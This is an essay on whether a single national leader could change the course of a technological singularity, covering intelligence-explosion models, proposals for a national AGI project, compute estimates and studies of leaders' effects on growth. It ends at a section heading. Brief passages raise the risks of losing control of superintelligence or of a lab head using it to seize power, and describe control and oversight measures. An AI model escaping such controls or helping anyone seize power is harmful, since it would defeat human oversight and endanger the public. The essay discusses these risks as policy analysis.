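# Whether one national leader's priorities could shape the path to a technological singularity

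## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machines improve their own successors so fast that earlier trends are no longer a guide to what follows. Nobody knows whether such a period will come. People who expect one disagree about whether a single head of government could change its course by making advanced AI a first priority. Proposals for a national AI project assume that a leader could, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks politics makes almost no difference to the pace of technology. Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "change its course".

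### The singularity and related ideas

The core idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good held that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and people would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not to happen in the twentieth century, but it did not.

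Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he quoted Good's passage and described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". John von Neumann had earlier used the word for accelerating change in general, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential part. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that ends in about four years.

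Mathematicians use "singularity" more exactly, and the two senses are easy to mix up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, starts from a standard model in which A stands for the capability of AI systems:

dA/dt = k·A^r

If r is 1, growth is exponential and A doubles at regular intervals. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A approaches infinity at a finite date, which is the mathematical singularity. But growth can be faster than exponential without a singularity. If the rate of growth is proportional to A·log A, for example, A rises as a double exponential but remains finite at every date. A true singularity also requires the time for one round of self-improvement to shrink towards zero. The paper's author doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, so the looser sense is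 the useful one for political purposes.

The model does help to estimate how much a leader could speed up AI progress. Whatever r is, the time to reach any given level of capability is inversely proportional to k, so a leader who somehow doubled k would halve the wait. In versions that economists favour, k depends on compute (the chips, and the running time on them, that AI developers use) raised to a power λ. This power is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A government that can add compute can therefore shorten the wait in this model, but if λ is below 1, doubling compute cuts the wait by less than half. For illustration, if λ were one half, doubling the compute that goes into AI research would shorten the wait by about 29 per cent.

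Today "intelligence explosion" usually means rapid growth in AI capability from AI systems doing AI research. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson estimates that perhaps a few dozen top human researchers drive the biggest innovations. A company with an AI as capable as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three possible feedback loops. AI can improve AI software, and each round takes about three months, the time to train a new leading model. AI can also improve chip designs, which takes longer, or robots can build more chip factories, which takes years. They give about even odds that the software loop alone would keep accelerating if regulation and other human bottlenecks did not slow it.

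Davidson and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would most likely start in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. One that also needed robots and factories might involve China and the Gulf states much more. Which national leader to worry about therefore depends partly on engineering facts that no leader chooses.

AI could change the world a great deal without a singularity. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could qualify by doing, at similar cost, the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Readers tended to underestimate the scale of such a transition, so *What Open Philanthropy Means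 by "Transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser) charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change after the Industrial Revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

Transformative AI need not be superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. An AI could transform the economy by excelling in just a few of them. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" as a name for all AI. Bostrom's sense is far narrower, and it is the one that bears on a singularity.)

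### Who builds frontier AI

Companies produced over 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. The United States produced 59 of that year's notable models and China produced 35. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

Fewer companies compete at the frontier. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) describes a market that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominated until recently, and argues that OpenAI is now falling behind because it lacks capital. Shares in Anthropic and Google's parent company trade on the stock exchange, while OpenAI has yet to list. No state owns any of the three, so a US president who wants something from one of them cannot direct it as an owner could.

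Open-weight models trail them. Their developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

### Four things a leader might change

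"Trajectory" covers when transformative AI arrives, who controls it, how safely its developers build it, and how people share the benefits. A leader could change any one of these without much affecting the others.

A national leader could change the timing of a singularity without changing who builds it or how. If a president cleared the way for new power stations and data centres, laboratories might get their compute a year early, and the same companies would reach the same point sooner with the same safety practices. A government that bought a controlling stake in a laboratory but kept its staff and schedule would change who controls the technology without changing when it arrives.

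One current example of how a leader could affect safety is a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release, which Siegler (2026) discusses in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* Vetting can change how much testing a model gets before the public can use it, but it doesn't affect ownership. It may delay the release, but the company already has the model by then and can keep using it for research.

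Distribution gets the least discussion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised it in an Oxford lecture in May 2026. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) expects compute to stay scarce for some years and asks whether markets alone should decide its uses or society should steer some of it towards, say, science. A leader who reserved a tenth of the country's compute for medical research would change who gains from AI, but would only modestly affect when it arrives or who owns it.

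The four affect one another. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leading developer and a rival a few months behind. A few months' difference in timing could therefore determine who ends up in control.

### The counterfactual test

After the US election of November 2024, an OpenAI employee speculated online that Donald Trump might become known as the "AGI president". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. Firstpost's *AI Singularity might take place under Trump presidency, AI experts are worried* (2024) reported the remark along with a good deal of alarm from Reddit users. The phrase conflates being in office when AGI arrives with having much to do with its arrival, and a president could do the first without the second.

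We can separate a leader's effect from other causes by imagining a plausible alternative in office and asking what would change. The political scientist Gautam Mukunda defines a leader's impact as the difference between what happened and what would have happened under the most likely alternative leader, in a passage from his book *Indispensable* quoted in Leading Blog's *Do Leaders Really Matter?* (2012). The comparison is with the person who nearly got the job, not with an ideal statesman or no leader at all.

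Some famous leaders may have mattered less than their reputations suggest. In *The paths of glory*, a 2011 doctoral thesis, Mukunda finds that the other available candidates for prime minister would have handled Hitler much as Neville Chamberlain did. Where Chamberlain disagreed with them, British policy followed their preferences. Churchill's preferences were unusual, and they determined policy once he took office. Mukunda says in Big Think's *Can Leaders Be Measured Like Baseball Players?* that leaders generally matter either not at all or a huge amount. If that is right, the average effect of leaders is a poor guide to how much any particular leader matters.

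Fred Greenstein, another student of political leadership, argued, in Good Authority's summary, that leaders matter little in routine decisions and in emergencies where only one response is obvious. The second case challenges the idea that a president could decide the course of AI. If every plausible president would conclude that China leaves no choice but to race, then the race does not depend on who is elected, however strongly that person feels about it.

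A claim about a leader's importance is also incomplete unless it names who would otherwise hold office. A president may make hardly any difference to AI policy compared with their own running mate, but a large difference compared with the opposing candidate.

Under this test, the claim has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, one leader determines the outcome, and replacing them with the alternative would change the future in most of the ways that matter. In the weak version, one leader noticeably shifts timing or control. What counts as noticeable depends on how fast events move. Six months would matter little in a transition lasting fifty years, but it would matter more if an AI capable of developing its own successor arrived within two years, as Clark thinks it could.

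Vinge rejected the strong version, at least on whether the singularity happens. He argued that work would continue even if every government feared it, because advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is a serious argument against a permanent ban, but it doesn't count against a delay of some years. It also implies that a leader can have a large influence on who controls the technology, since a ban that hands it to another country changes who gets it. Vinge left room for this sort of influence. He wrote that people can still set the "initial conditions", as a small nudge can start an avalanche, though it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

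### Five links

For a leader's priorities to shape the trajectory, five things have to be true.

1. The leader wants something specific from AI, and the likely alternative would not have wanted it too.
2. The leader has the power to order it.
3. The state can run the research, or restrain it, well enough to carry out the order.
4. Rival states and markets do not cancel the effect.
5. The effect lasts beyond the leader's term of office.

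The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Nearly any candidate would support the goal of "leading the world in AI", so it doesn't distinguish one candidate from another.

A break in any link weakens the claim, and modest doubts add up. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all five hold about one time in three. At 60 per cent, they all hold about one time in thirteen. Real links can also hold partway; for example, rivals might cancel half of an effect. The strong version of the claim needs the chain to hold almost completely, but the weak version can still be true if some of the effect is lost.

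How much each link matters depends on what the leader is trying to do. Acceleration is the easiest aim. The companies already want to go fast, so nobody has to coerce them and the state needn't run any research. Rivals who speed up in response may erase the country's lead, but they still bring transformative AI forward. It also matters less if a successor changes course, because the data centres are already there. The first link is the weak one, because a president who pays for chips that investors would have bought anyway has changed little. Anthropic raised $107 billion from its stock-market debut and a private placement, according to Pejic.

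Restraint depends mainly on different links. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists measures it might involve: careful monitoring, limits on how much capability may rise in a month, enforced pauses at certain levels, and bans on particular methods of self-improvement. A government doesn't need to be able to build frontier AI to do any of this, but it does need to know what is happening inside the companies that build it. Beyond that, success depends almost entirely on the fourth link, for the reason Vinge gives. Clark would probably welcome a slowdown if one could be arranged, but sees developers in several countries competing commercially and geopolitically. What the fifth link requires depends on the goal. A permanent ban has to survive every later government, while a two-year pause succeeds if it ends on schedule.

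Seizing control depends most on the second and third links. The leader must have authority over companies that the state does not own, and the state must then keep the research going without driving away the researchers. Rivals can keep working as long as they stay behind, but that is less certain when capable open-weight models are free to download. Succession complicates the last link. Control that belongs to an office passes to whoever holds the office next, so the leader who takes charge of the technology may not be the one who decides how to use it.

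## The argument for a state-directed AI programme

A state-directed programme is an AI effort whose goals, money and staff a government sets, whether or not companies do the work. It could give a head of government influence over all four parts of the trajectory at once. Three American documents from 2024 and 2025 make most of the public case for one. They differ in emphasis, but put together, their argument goes roughly like this:

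1. AI far more capable than people at almost everything could arrive within a few years, and whoever controls it first may gain a decisive military advantage.
2. China will try to get it first, by building it or by stealing it.
3. Private laboratories cannot protect such a system from thieves who work for a state.
4. Nobody elected the executives who run these laboratories, and no outside body can reliably overrule them.
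5. Competing companies will not slow down when safety requires it, and they divide up compute that would go further in one place.
6. A government can supply the security, the chain of command and the pooled resources that companies cannot.

Therefore, the US government should take charge of building superintelligence, and should start early enough to prepare.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a government would do better than the laboratories. Someone can accept that the laboratories are insecure and unaccountable and still doubt that a government would be an improvement.

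### Three versions of the proposal

The best-known version of this argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He envisages something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between cloud companies, laboratories and the government, so the project need not involve nationalisation. He suggests the Senate should confirm its key officials.

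Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is almost enough to justify a state-directed programme. If Chinese intelligence made stealing model weights (the trained parameters, in effect a copy of the system) its top priority, he thinks a private company probably couldn't stop it without help from US intelligence agencies. He also thinks the head of a private laboratory with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he writes. He considers regulation too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. If safety test results were ambiguous, someone would have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, and rival companies would find it hard to coordinate a delay.

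This argument makes the individual leader less important than one might expect. Aschenbrenner calls the project inevitable and says the need for government holds "regardless of the Administration". He leaves open when the government acts, which allies join and whether the project is competently run. By the counterfactual test, a president could matter by starting the project two years earlier than the likely alternative president would have, or by choosing a better person to run it.

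The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal on 19 November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission said little about who would be in charge. Its member Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, as in the Apollo programme, and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". A president adopting the idea would have had to decide most of the programme's design.

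Kuiken's main reason was speed. He thought the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. That answer doesn't address the possibility that nobody could control it.

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, give the most detailed plan. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special-forces operators, laboratory researchers and constitutional lawyers. They concluded that if one department oversaw a national project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure, security and nonproliferation. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including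 some inside the government, thought the government would be bad at running such a project day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the government to supervising at a high level and closely monitoring security, AI control and the chain of command. The laboratories would do the research as partners.

They also doubt that the government could pay for everything. Private investors would keep funding more capable AI in return for profits from any models the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. This is a rather limited form of state direction, since private investors would still supply much of the money.

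Harris and Harris order their priorities differently from the Commission. They would first delay China's progress, then secure American research, and only then push towards superintelligence, because without security any American advance may help China just as much. Their evidence on security is worrying, but it is hard to check because many of their sources are anonymous and the published version has redactions. One researcher said colleagues joked that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies probably had everything. Harris and Harris also describe attacks costing $20,000 that could disable a multi-billion-dollar facility for six months.

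### What has happened to the predictions

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have so far been more accurate than his political ones. He expected superintelligence by 2030, which many readers found absurdly early. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year.

He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, so he may still be right. As of December 2026, the laboratories have not merged, and Congress has not created the programme that the Commission wanted. The White House vetting plan covers only finished models and would not direct the research. In September, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) described American strategy as mostly "acceleration", which relies on markets and competition to produce safety.

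Aschenbrenner also predicted that the United States would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026. Harris and Harris thought Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory by 2025. But a successful theft might never become public, so outsiders can't reliably judge whether the prediction came true.

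Aschenbrenner was too pessimistic about open models, which he expected to lag a couple of years behind the leading ones. By August 2026, Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 had come much closer than that. This weakens the security case for a state programme, because even perfect secrecy protects only a short lead if Chinese developers can publish models not far behind the American ones. Aschenbrenner could reply that a lead of months might decide a war, or that theft partly explains the small gap.

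### How large a national project could be

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated the largest training run a national project could manage. They assumed the government starts the project, pools the private sector's compute, and brings total investment to the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or Apollo reached at its peak. They also assumed ample money and political support, and looked mainly at physical limits.

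Their answer was 2×10²⁹ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times as much computation as the largest training run as of July 2025, when they wrote, and 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's.

At the peak of Apollo, NASA received about 0.8 per cent of US GDP; the same share would now be $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho suppose that a project spends this much for three years, that 80 per cent goes on hardware, and that each year a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing. If the chips then run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, using low-precision arithmetic to double the rate, they perform about 1.2×10²⁹ operations. A second method, which extrapolates Nvidia's sales to American companies, gives 27 million H100-class chips and about 3×10²⁹ operations.

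Running those chips would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think this is feasible because developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, that such heavy demand could raise prices, and that engineers need time for trial runs before they scale up a design.

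Private companies already spend on this scale. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, puts the yearly investment committed to one private venture, Stargate, at around $100 billion, and gives a similar figure for what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost today. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI, according to a figure cited by Harris and Harris. That total is more than Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized budget. In 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of five such companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

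A government could pool the compute of separate projects. Berg and Ho calculate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which would bring scaling forward by about a year.

### How much time a programme could save

A short derivation shows where that year comes from. Let C be the compute of the largest project today, and let k be the factor by which it multiplies each year. (This k is not the coefficient in the growth model for intelligence explosions.) After t years the largest project has C·k^t. It reaches some fixed threshold T when C·k^t = T, so

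t = ln(T/C) / ln(k)

Now suppose that a programme multiplies compute by m at the start, and growth then carries on as before. The threshold arrives when m·C·k^t = T, so

t = [ln(T/C) − ln(m)] / ln(k)

The difference between the two is the time saved:

years saved = ln(m) / ln(k)

The time saved is the same however distant the threshold is, unless the initial jump in compute already overshoots it. If a programme triples compute and compute normally grows fourfold a year, the saving is ln(3)/ln(4), or about 0.8 years.

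The formula also agrees with Berg and Ho's larger estimate, that a full national project would be about two years ahead of schedule. If compute grew fourfold each year, it would rise 32-fold from July 2025 to the end of 2027. Their project would raise it 500-fold, about 16 times as much, which is equivalent to ln(16)/ln(4) = 2 extra years of growth.

The right value of k is less certain. The most recent figure comes from Epoch AI, which found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. However, this measures data centres, not training runs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year and the world's total stock 2.25-fold. The last column below uses 4.5 for m, the middle of Berg and Ho's range for pooling.

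| What is growing | k | Years saved if m = 3 | Years saved if m = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, Berg and Ho's baseline | 4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Leading company's compute, AI 2027 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Largest data centre, Epoch AI | 3.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| World stock of AI compute, AI 2027 | 2.25 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

All of these figures assume that compute is the bottleneck, but Aschenbrenner attributes only part of AI progress to compute. In the introduction to *Situational Awareness*, he estimates that compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined gain of about tenfold. At that rate, tripling the number of chips saves ln(3)/ln(10) years, or just under six months. It might save more if researchers used the extra chips to find better algorithms, and less if secrecy stopped them from sharing ideas. If the bottleneck is instead the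 time engineers need to test each step up in scale, more chips may save hardly any time.

The formula also assumes that later growth is unchanged, and pooling makes this unlikely. In the AI 2027 forecast, the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, partly because the world has more chips each year and partly because the company's share of them rises. A project that has pooled all the country's chips can't increase its share of them. Suppose it starts with 4.5 times the leading company's compute but then grows only 2.25-fold a year. It would reach a threshold 16 times above today's largest project in about 1.6 years, compared with 2.3 years for the company. That saves about eight months, rather than the fifteen the formula gives. The company would catch up with the project after a little more than three and a half years.

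The assumption could also fail in the other direction. Companies whose capital spending exceeds their cash flow have to borrow the difference or raise it from investors, and may not be able to do so for long. If growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the 16-fold threshold would be four years away instead of two. A government that kept growth at fourfold would then reach it two years sooner, even without an initial jump. This is probably the best argument that a state programme would be faster, but it holds only if private money runs short.

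### Objections and replies

*The AI guys meet national security*, a reply published a week after Aschenbrenner's essay, accuses him of assuming away ordinary politics. Data centres and power stations on the scale he describes need permits and environmental approval, and raise antitrust concerns. He seems to expect these obstacles to vanish by about 2027, which the reply compares to "a political singularity which is just as fantastical as his technological one".

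Aschenbrenner expects the government to act on AI as suddenly as it did on Covid, once AI frightens people enough. In February 2020 hardly anyone in government took Covid seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. This is a fair point about how fast Congress can spend. But Harris and Harris think Congress would probably fund a state-directed project only after AI had shown abilities close to those of weapons of mass destruction, and that by then it would be too late to build the project securely.

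If they are right, a useful programme has to start before ordinary politics would support one, and that would take an unusual leader. Events since 2024 are consistent with this. The investment came much faster than sceptics expected, but it came from companies, and there has been no state takeover.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts much more of Aschenbrenner's case. It grants that the investment will produce AGI and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but denies that a state takeover follows. Electricity, aerospace and the internet are very important to armed forces, yet the United States left them largely in private hands. A reader pointed out in reply that none of those industries had a single hard step that a state could control. Nuclear weapons had one in uranium enrichment, and AI may have one in its huge computing clusters.

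The reply shows that a government could control AI development at the clusters, but not that it has to own what happens inside them. The two sides also overlap, since aerospace is one of the sceptic's examples of an industry the government has not taken over, while Aschenbrenner offers Boeing as a model for the project. If a Boeing-style contract counts as state control, his prediction is much easier to fulfil, but we can infer much less from it about whether a president would be in charge.

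Winning the AI race guarantees a country no economic, social or military benefit unless it knows how to turn AI into one, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This objection applies most directly to the Commission, which made acquiring AGI the goal. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that a government that oversteps in its dealings with the laboratories would slow innovation and make other countries trust American technology less. A bid for dominance might also provoke sabotage by rivals, a risk central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025).

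Harris and Harris acknowledge a weakness in the democratic argument for a programme. They warn that a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. Secrecy requires a small group, and checks and balances take time to build. Their remedies include independent sign-off for major decisions, protection for whistleblowers, the ability to halt development, and an oversight team that talks to researchers directly instead of through their managers. They admit that nobody has designed oversight for anything like this. Aschenbrenner defends a programme on the grounds that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the laboratories' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. That is a good reason to prefer a government to a chief executive, although those institutions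 have never had to restrain a president with a superintelligence.

AI 2040's *Plan A*, published by a team of forecasters in July 2026, rejects the goal itself. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Harris and Harris want to preserve the option of not building superintelligence if nobody can control it, but they think keeping that option depends on better intelligence about China's progress. They report that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China or Russia seriously.

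### Keeping options open

The research institute RAND published an alternative in 2026 that does not require a president to choose between these positions yet. Clark summarises its "Freedom of Action" strategy, which starts from five things that nobody knows:

- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth the risk
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably
- whether countries can agree on restraint
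- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether technology controls can suppress a rival's programme

RAND compares seven strategies, from an American bid for dominance to a verified global halt, and each makes sense under different assumptions. Dominance makes sense only if one country can gain and keep a decisive lead. If danger is close, strategies that buy time look better. RAND therefore recommends that the United States invest now in measures that would be useful under many assumptions, including AI safety, visibility into frontier systems at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans.

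Other RAND researchers have reached similar positions. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes concentrating on avoiding strategic disaster during the race, rather than trying to win or slow it. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues for a security architecture that keeps competing powers stable enough for people to work out how to live with advanced AI.

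Supporters of a national project can reply that a president who waits for more evidence may lose the chance to run a secure one. Harris and Harris point out that secure data centres take years to build, that engineers can't redesign chips overnight, and that nobody can add proper security to a finished facility. This is a strong argument against simply waiting, but a weaker one against RAND's strategy. As Clark stresses, that strategy would require the country to spend a lot of money now, and some of it would go on the same things. Harris and Harris want better security at the existing laboratories and direct contact between officials and technical researchers whether or not a national project goes ahead. A president could begin on both without deciding to build a superintelligence.

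## What past leaders and past state programmes show

The proposals for a national AI project assume that a leader's decision can cause a large change that would not otherwise happen. Economists have tested how much leaders affect economic growth. Several twentieth-century governments also each tried to build a particular technology, with very mixed results.

### Leaders who died in office

Comparing growth under one leader with growth under the next can mislead, because growth affects who stays in office. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president in a boom, and coups are rarer when an economy is growing fast. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of these deaths is more or less random and doesn't depend on the economy. They excluded assassinations, which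 may be a reaction to how a country is doing. Among 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 77 such deaths, 57 of which had enough growth data around them to use.

For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth varies from year to year anyway, so the two averages would differ even if leaders made no difference. If annual growth has variance σ² and leaders have no effect, the difference between two averages of T years has variance 2σ²/T. Now suppose that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds θ to annual growth, and that ρ is the correlation in quality between one leader and the next. The variance rises to

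2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

Dividing this by the variance without leader effects gives a ratio that Jones and Olken call J:

J = 1 + Tθ²(1 − ρ)/σ²

If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. Jones and Olken found 1.31. With T at five years, σ at 6 percentage points and ρ at zero, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year. This is a big effect: an economy that grows 1.5 points faster for a decade ends up about 16 per cent larger than it otherwise would. As a check, they moved the comparison back five or six years, to dates when the leader had not died, and the effect disappeared.

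The average combines very different results for autocracies and democracies. For the 29 autocrats in the sample, J was 1.62, and a one-standard-deviation change in leader quality changed growth by 2.1 points a year. For the 22 democratic leaders, J was 1.00, so Jones and Olken detected no effect, but 22 deaths are too few to rule out a modest one. J would have to exceed about 1.54 to pass the usual 5 per cent test, which requires a leader effect about a third as large as the normal yearly variation in growth. If a democracy's growth typically varies by three or four points, the test could easily miss an effect of one point.

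Among autocrats, the effect on economic growth was strongest in countries without political parties or a legislature, and Jones and Olken found no effect where parties existed. These subgroups are tiny, however, and one of the study's most dramatic examples is China, a party state whose economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent a year afterwards.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a test of leaders' effect on growth that doesn't rely on leaders' deaths. They measured how much of the variation in growth from 1876 to 2010 matched the periods when different leaders were in office. Then they shuffled the order of each country's leaders, kept the length of each leader's time in office the same, and measured again. The real order explained 27.5 per cent of the variation, and the shuffled orders explained 24.4 per cent on average. Leaders thus appear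 to explain nearly a quarter of the variation even when the analysis puts them in office at the wrong time. But only three of 1,000 shuffles explained more than the real order, so leaders do seem to matter.

Like Jones and Olken, Berry and Fowler found little evidence of leader effects in democracies and put the overall effect at about 1.5 points. The two estimates may agree partly by coincidence. Berry and Fowler attribute 24 per cent of the variation in growth to leaders, and their 1.5 points is about 24 per cent of the standard deviation of growth, which is 6 points. If the 24 per cent is a share of the variance instead, the effect is √0.24 × 6, or nearly 3 points.

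Their explanation for the weak effect in democracies is that a good leader may matter as much there as anywhere else, but elections may produce candidates so similar in quality that replacing one with another changes little. If so, the counterfactual test in a democracy depends on how much the candidates differ, and an election between two very different ones could still matter a lot.

Identifying which leaders made the difference is much harder. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contribution of 650 leaders to growth and could distinguish only about 45 of them from zero. Its simulations show why. They assume a typical leader effect of 1.5 points and random yearly variation of 5 points. The random part of average growth is still 5/√4 = 2.5 points over a four-year term and about 1.8 over eight years, so luck outweighs the typical leader's effect even after two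 full terms. Assuming that every leader had no effect gave more accurate estimates than using average growth in office.

Easterly and Pennings's highest-ranked leader was Seretse Khama of Botswana, who is famous for his country's growth. The leader with the most significant negative effect was Raoul Cédras of Haiti, whom most people have forgotten. Autocratic leaders did not dominate the list, because growth in autocracies is noisier as well as more sensitive to the leader. *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025), the journal version, also found that few leaders stand out.

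For AI, these studies are mainly a reason not to credit a president with whatever happened during the presidency. They don't show how much a leader can affect one technology. Growth depends on millions of decisions, while a leader can create a weapons programme with a single order, so a leader who can't noticeably change the growth rate might still be able to multiply one project's budget. Similarly, Berry and Fowler found that US state governors had a detectable effect on state revenue but not on incomes or employment.

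A programme may also outlast the leader who started it. Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945, three months before scientists tested the atomic bomb he had ordered, and Harry Truman decided how to use it.

### Roosevelt, Stalin and Kennedy

Roosevelt learned that an atomic bomb might be possible in October 1939, from a letter signed by Albert Einstein. He set up a committee, which initially received $6,000 for experiments. In October 1941, his science adviser Vannevar Bush told him that a British committee had concluded that year that a uranium bomb was feasible. Roosevelt approved a rapid research effort, and in June 1942 he approved construction on an industrial scale. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, most of which the government hid from Congress, and employed around 130,000 people at its peak.

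Wendell Willkie, who lost the 1940 election to Roosevelt, also favoured helping Britain. With the same scientists advising him and the country at war, he would probably have approved the atomic bomb project too, perhaps some months later. An isolationist president might never have received the British research results. Even a short delay could have mattered, because Japan surrendered less than a month after the first test. Roosevelt may therefore have had a large effect on whether the United States had a bomb in August 1945, even if he probably made little difference to whether anyone ever built one.

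Joseph Stalin had known for years about British and American work on an atomic bomb, but he gave the Soviet project only modest support during the war. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme. The Soviet government published no budget for it, but the CIA estimated in 1950 that it employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people, most of them in mining. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, using a design that spies had obtained from Los Alamos. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the programme a year or two.

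What another leader would have done is easier to judge here, because after Hiroshima it is hard to imagine any Soviet leader deciding against a bomb. Stalin could give the programme prisoners to mine uranium and first claim on the resources of a ruined economy, but a successor such as Vyacheslav Molotov or Georgy Malenkov could have done much the same. This is close to Greenstein's case of an emergency with one obvious response.

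John F. Kennedy's decision to go to the Moon is better evidence that an individual can matter. Dwight Eisenhower had declined to fund a lunar landing. In April 1961, the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit and an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed. Kennedy asked his vice-president to find a space programme in which the United States could beat the Soviets, and in May he asked Congress to commit to a landing before the end of the decade. Apollo cost about $25 billion and succeeded in July 1969. Richard Nixon, Kennedy's opponent in 1960, might also have wanted a dramatic reply to the Soviets, but neither market demand nor military need would have produced a Moon landing on its own.

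Apollo also shows how a leader's influence can fade. Kennedy's successors could meet his goal and then stop funding Moon missions. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. By 1970 the government had cancelled the last three planned missions, and the final crew left the Moon in December 1972.

### Germany, Soviet computers and Japan

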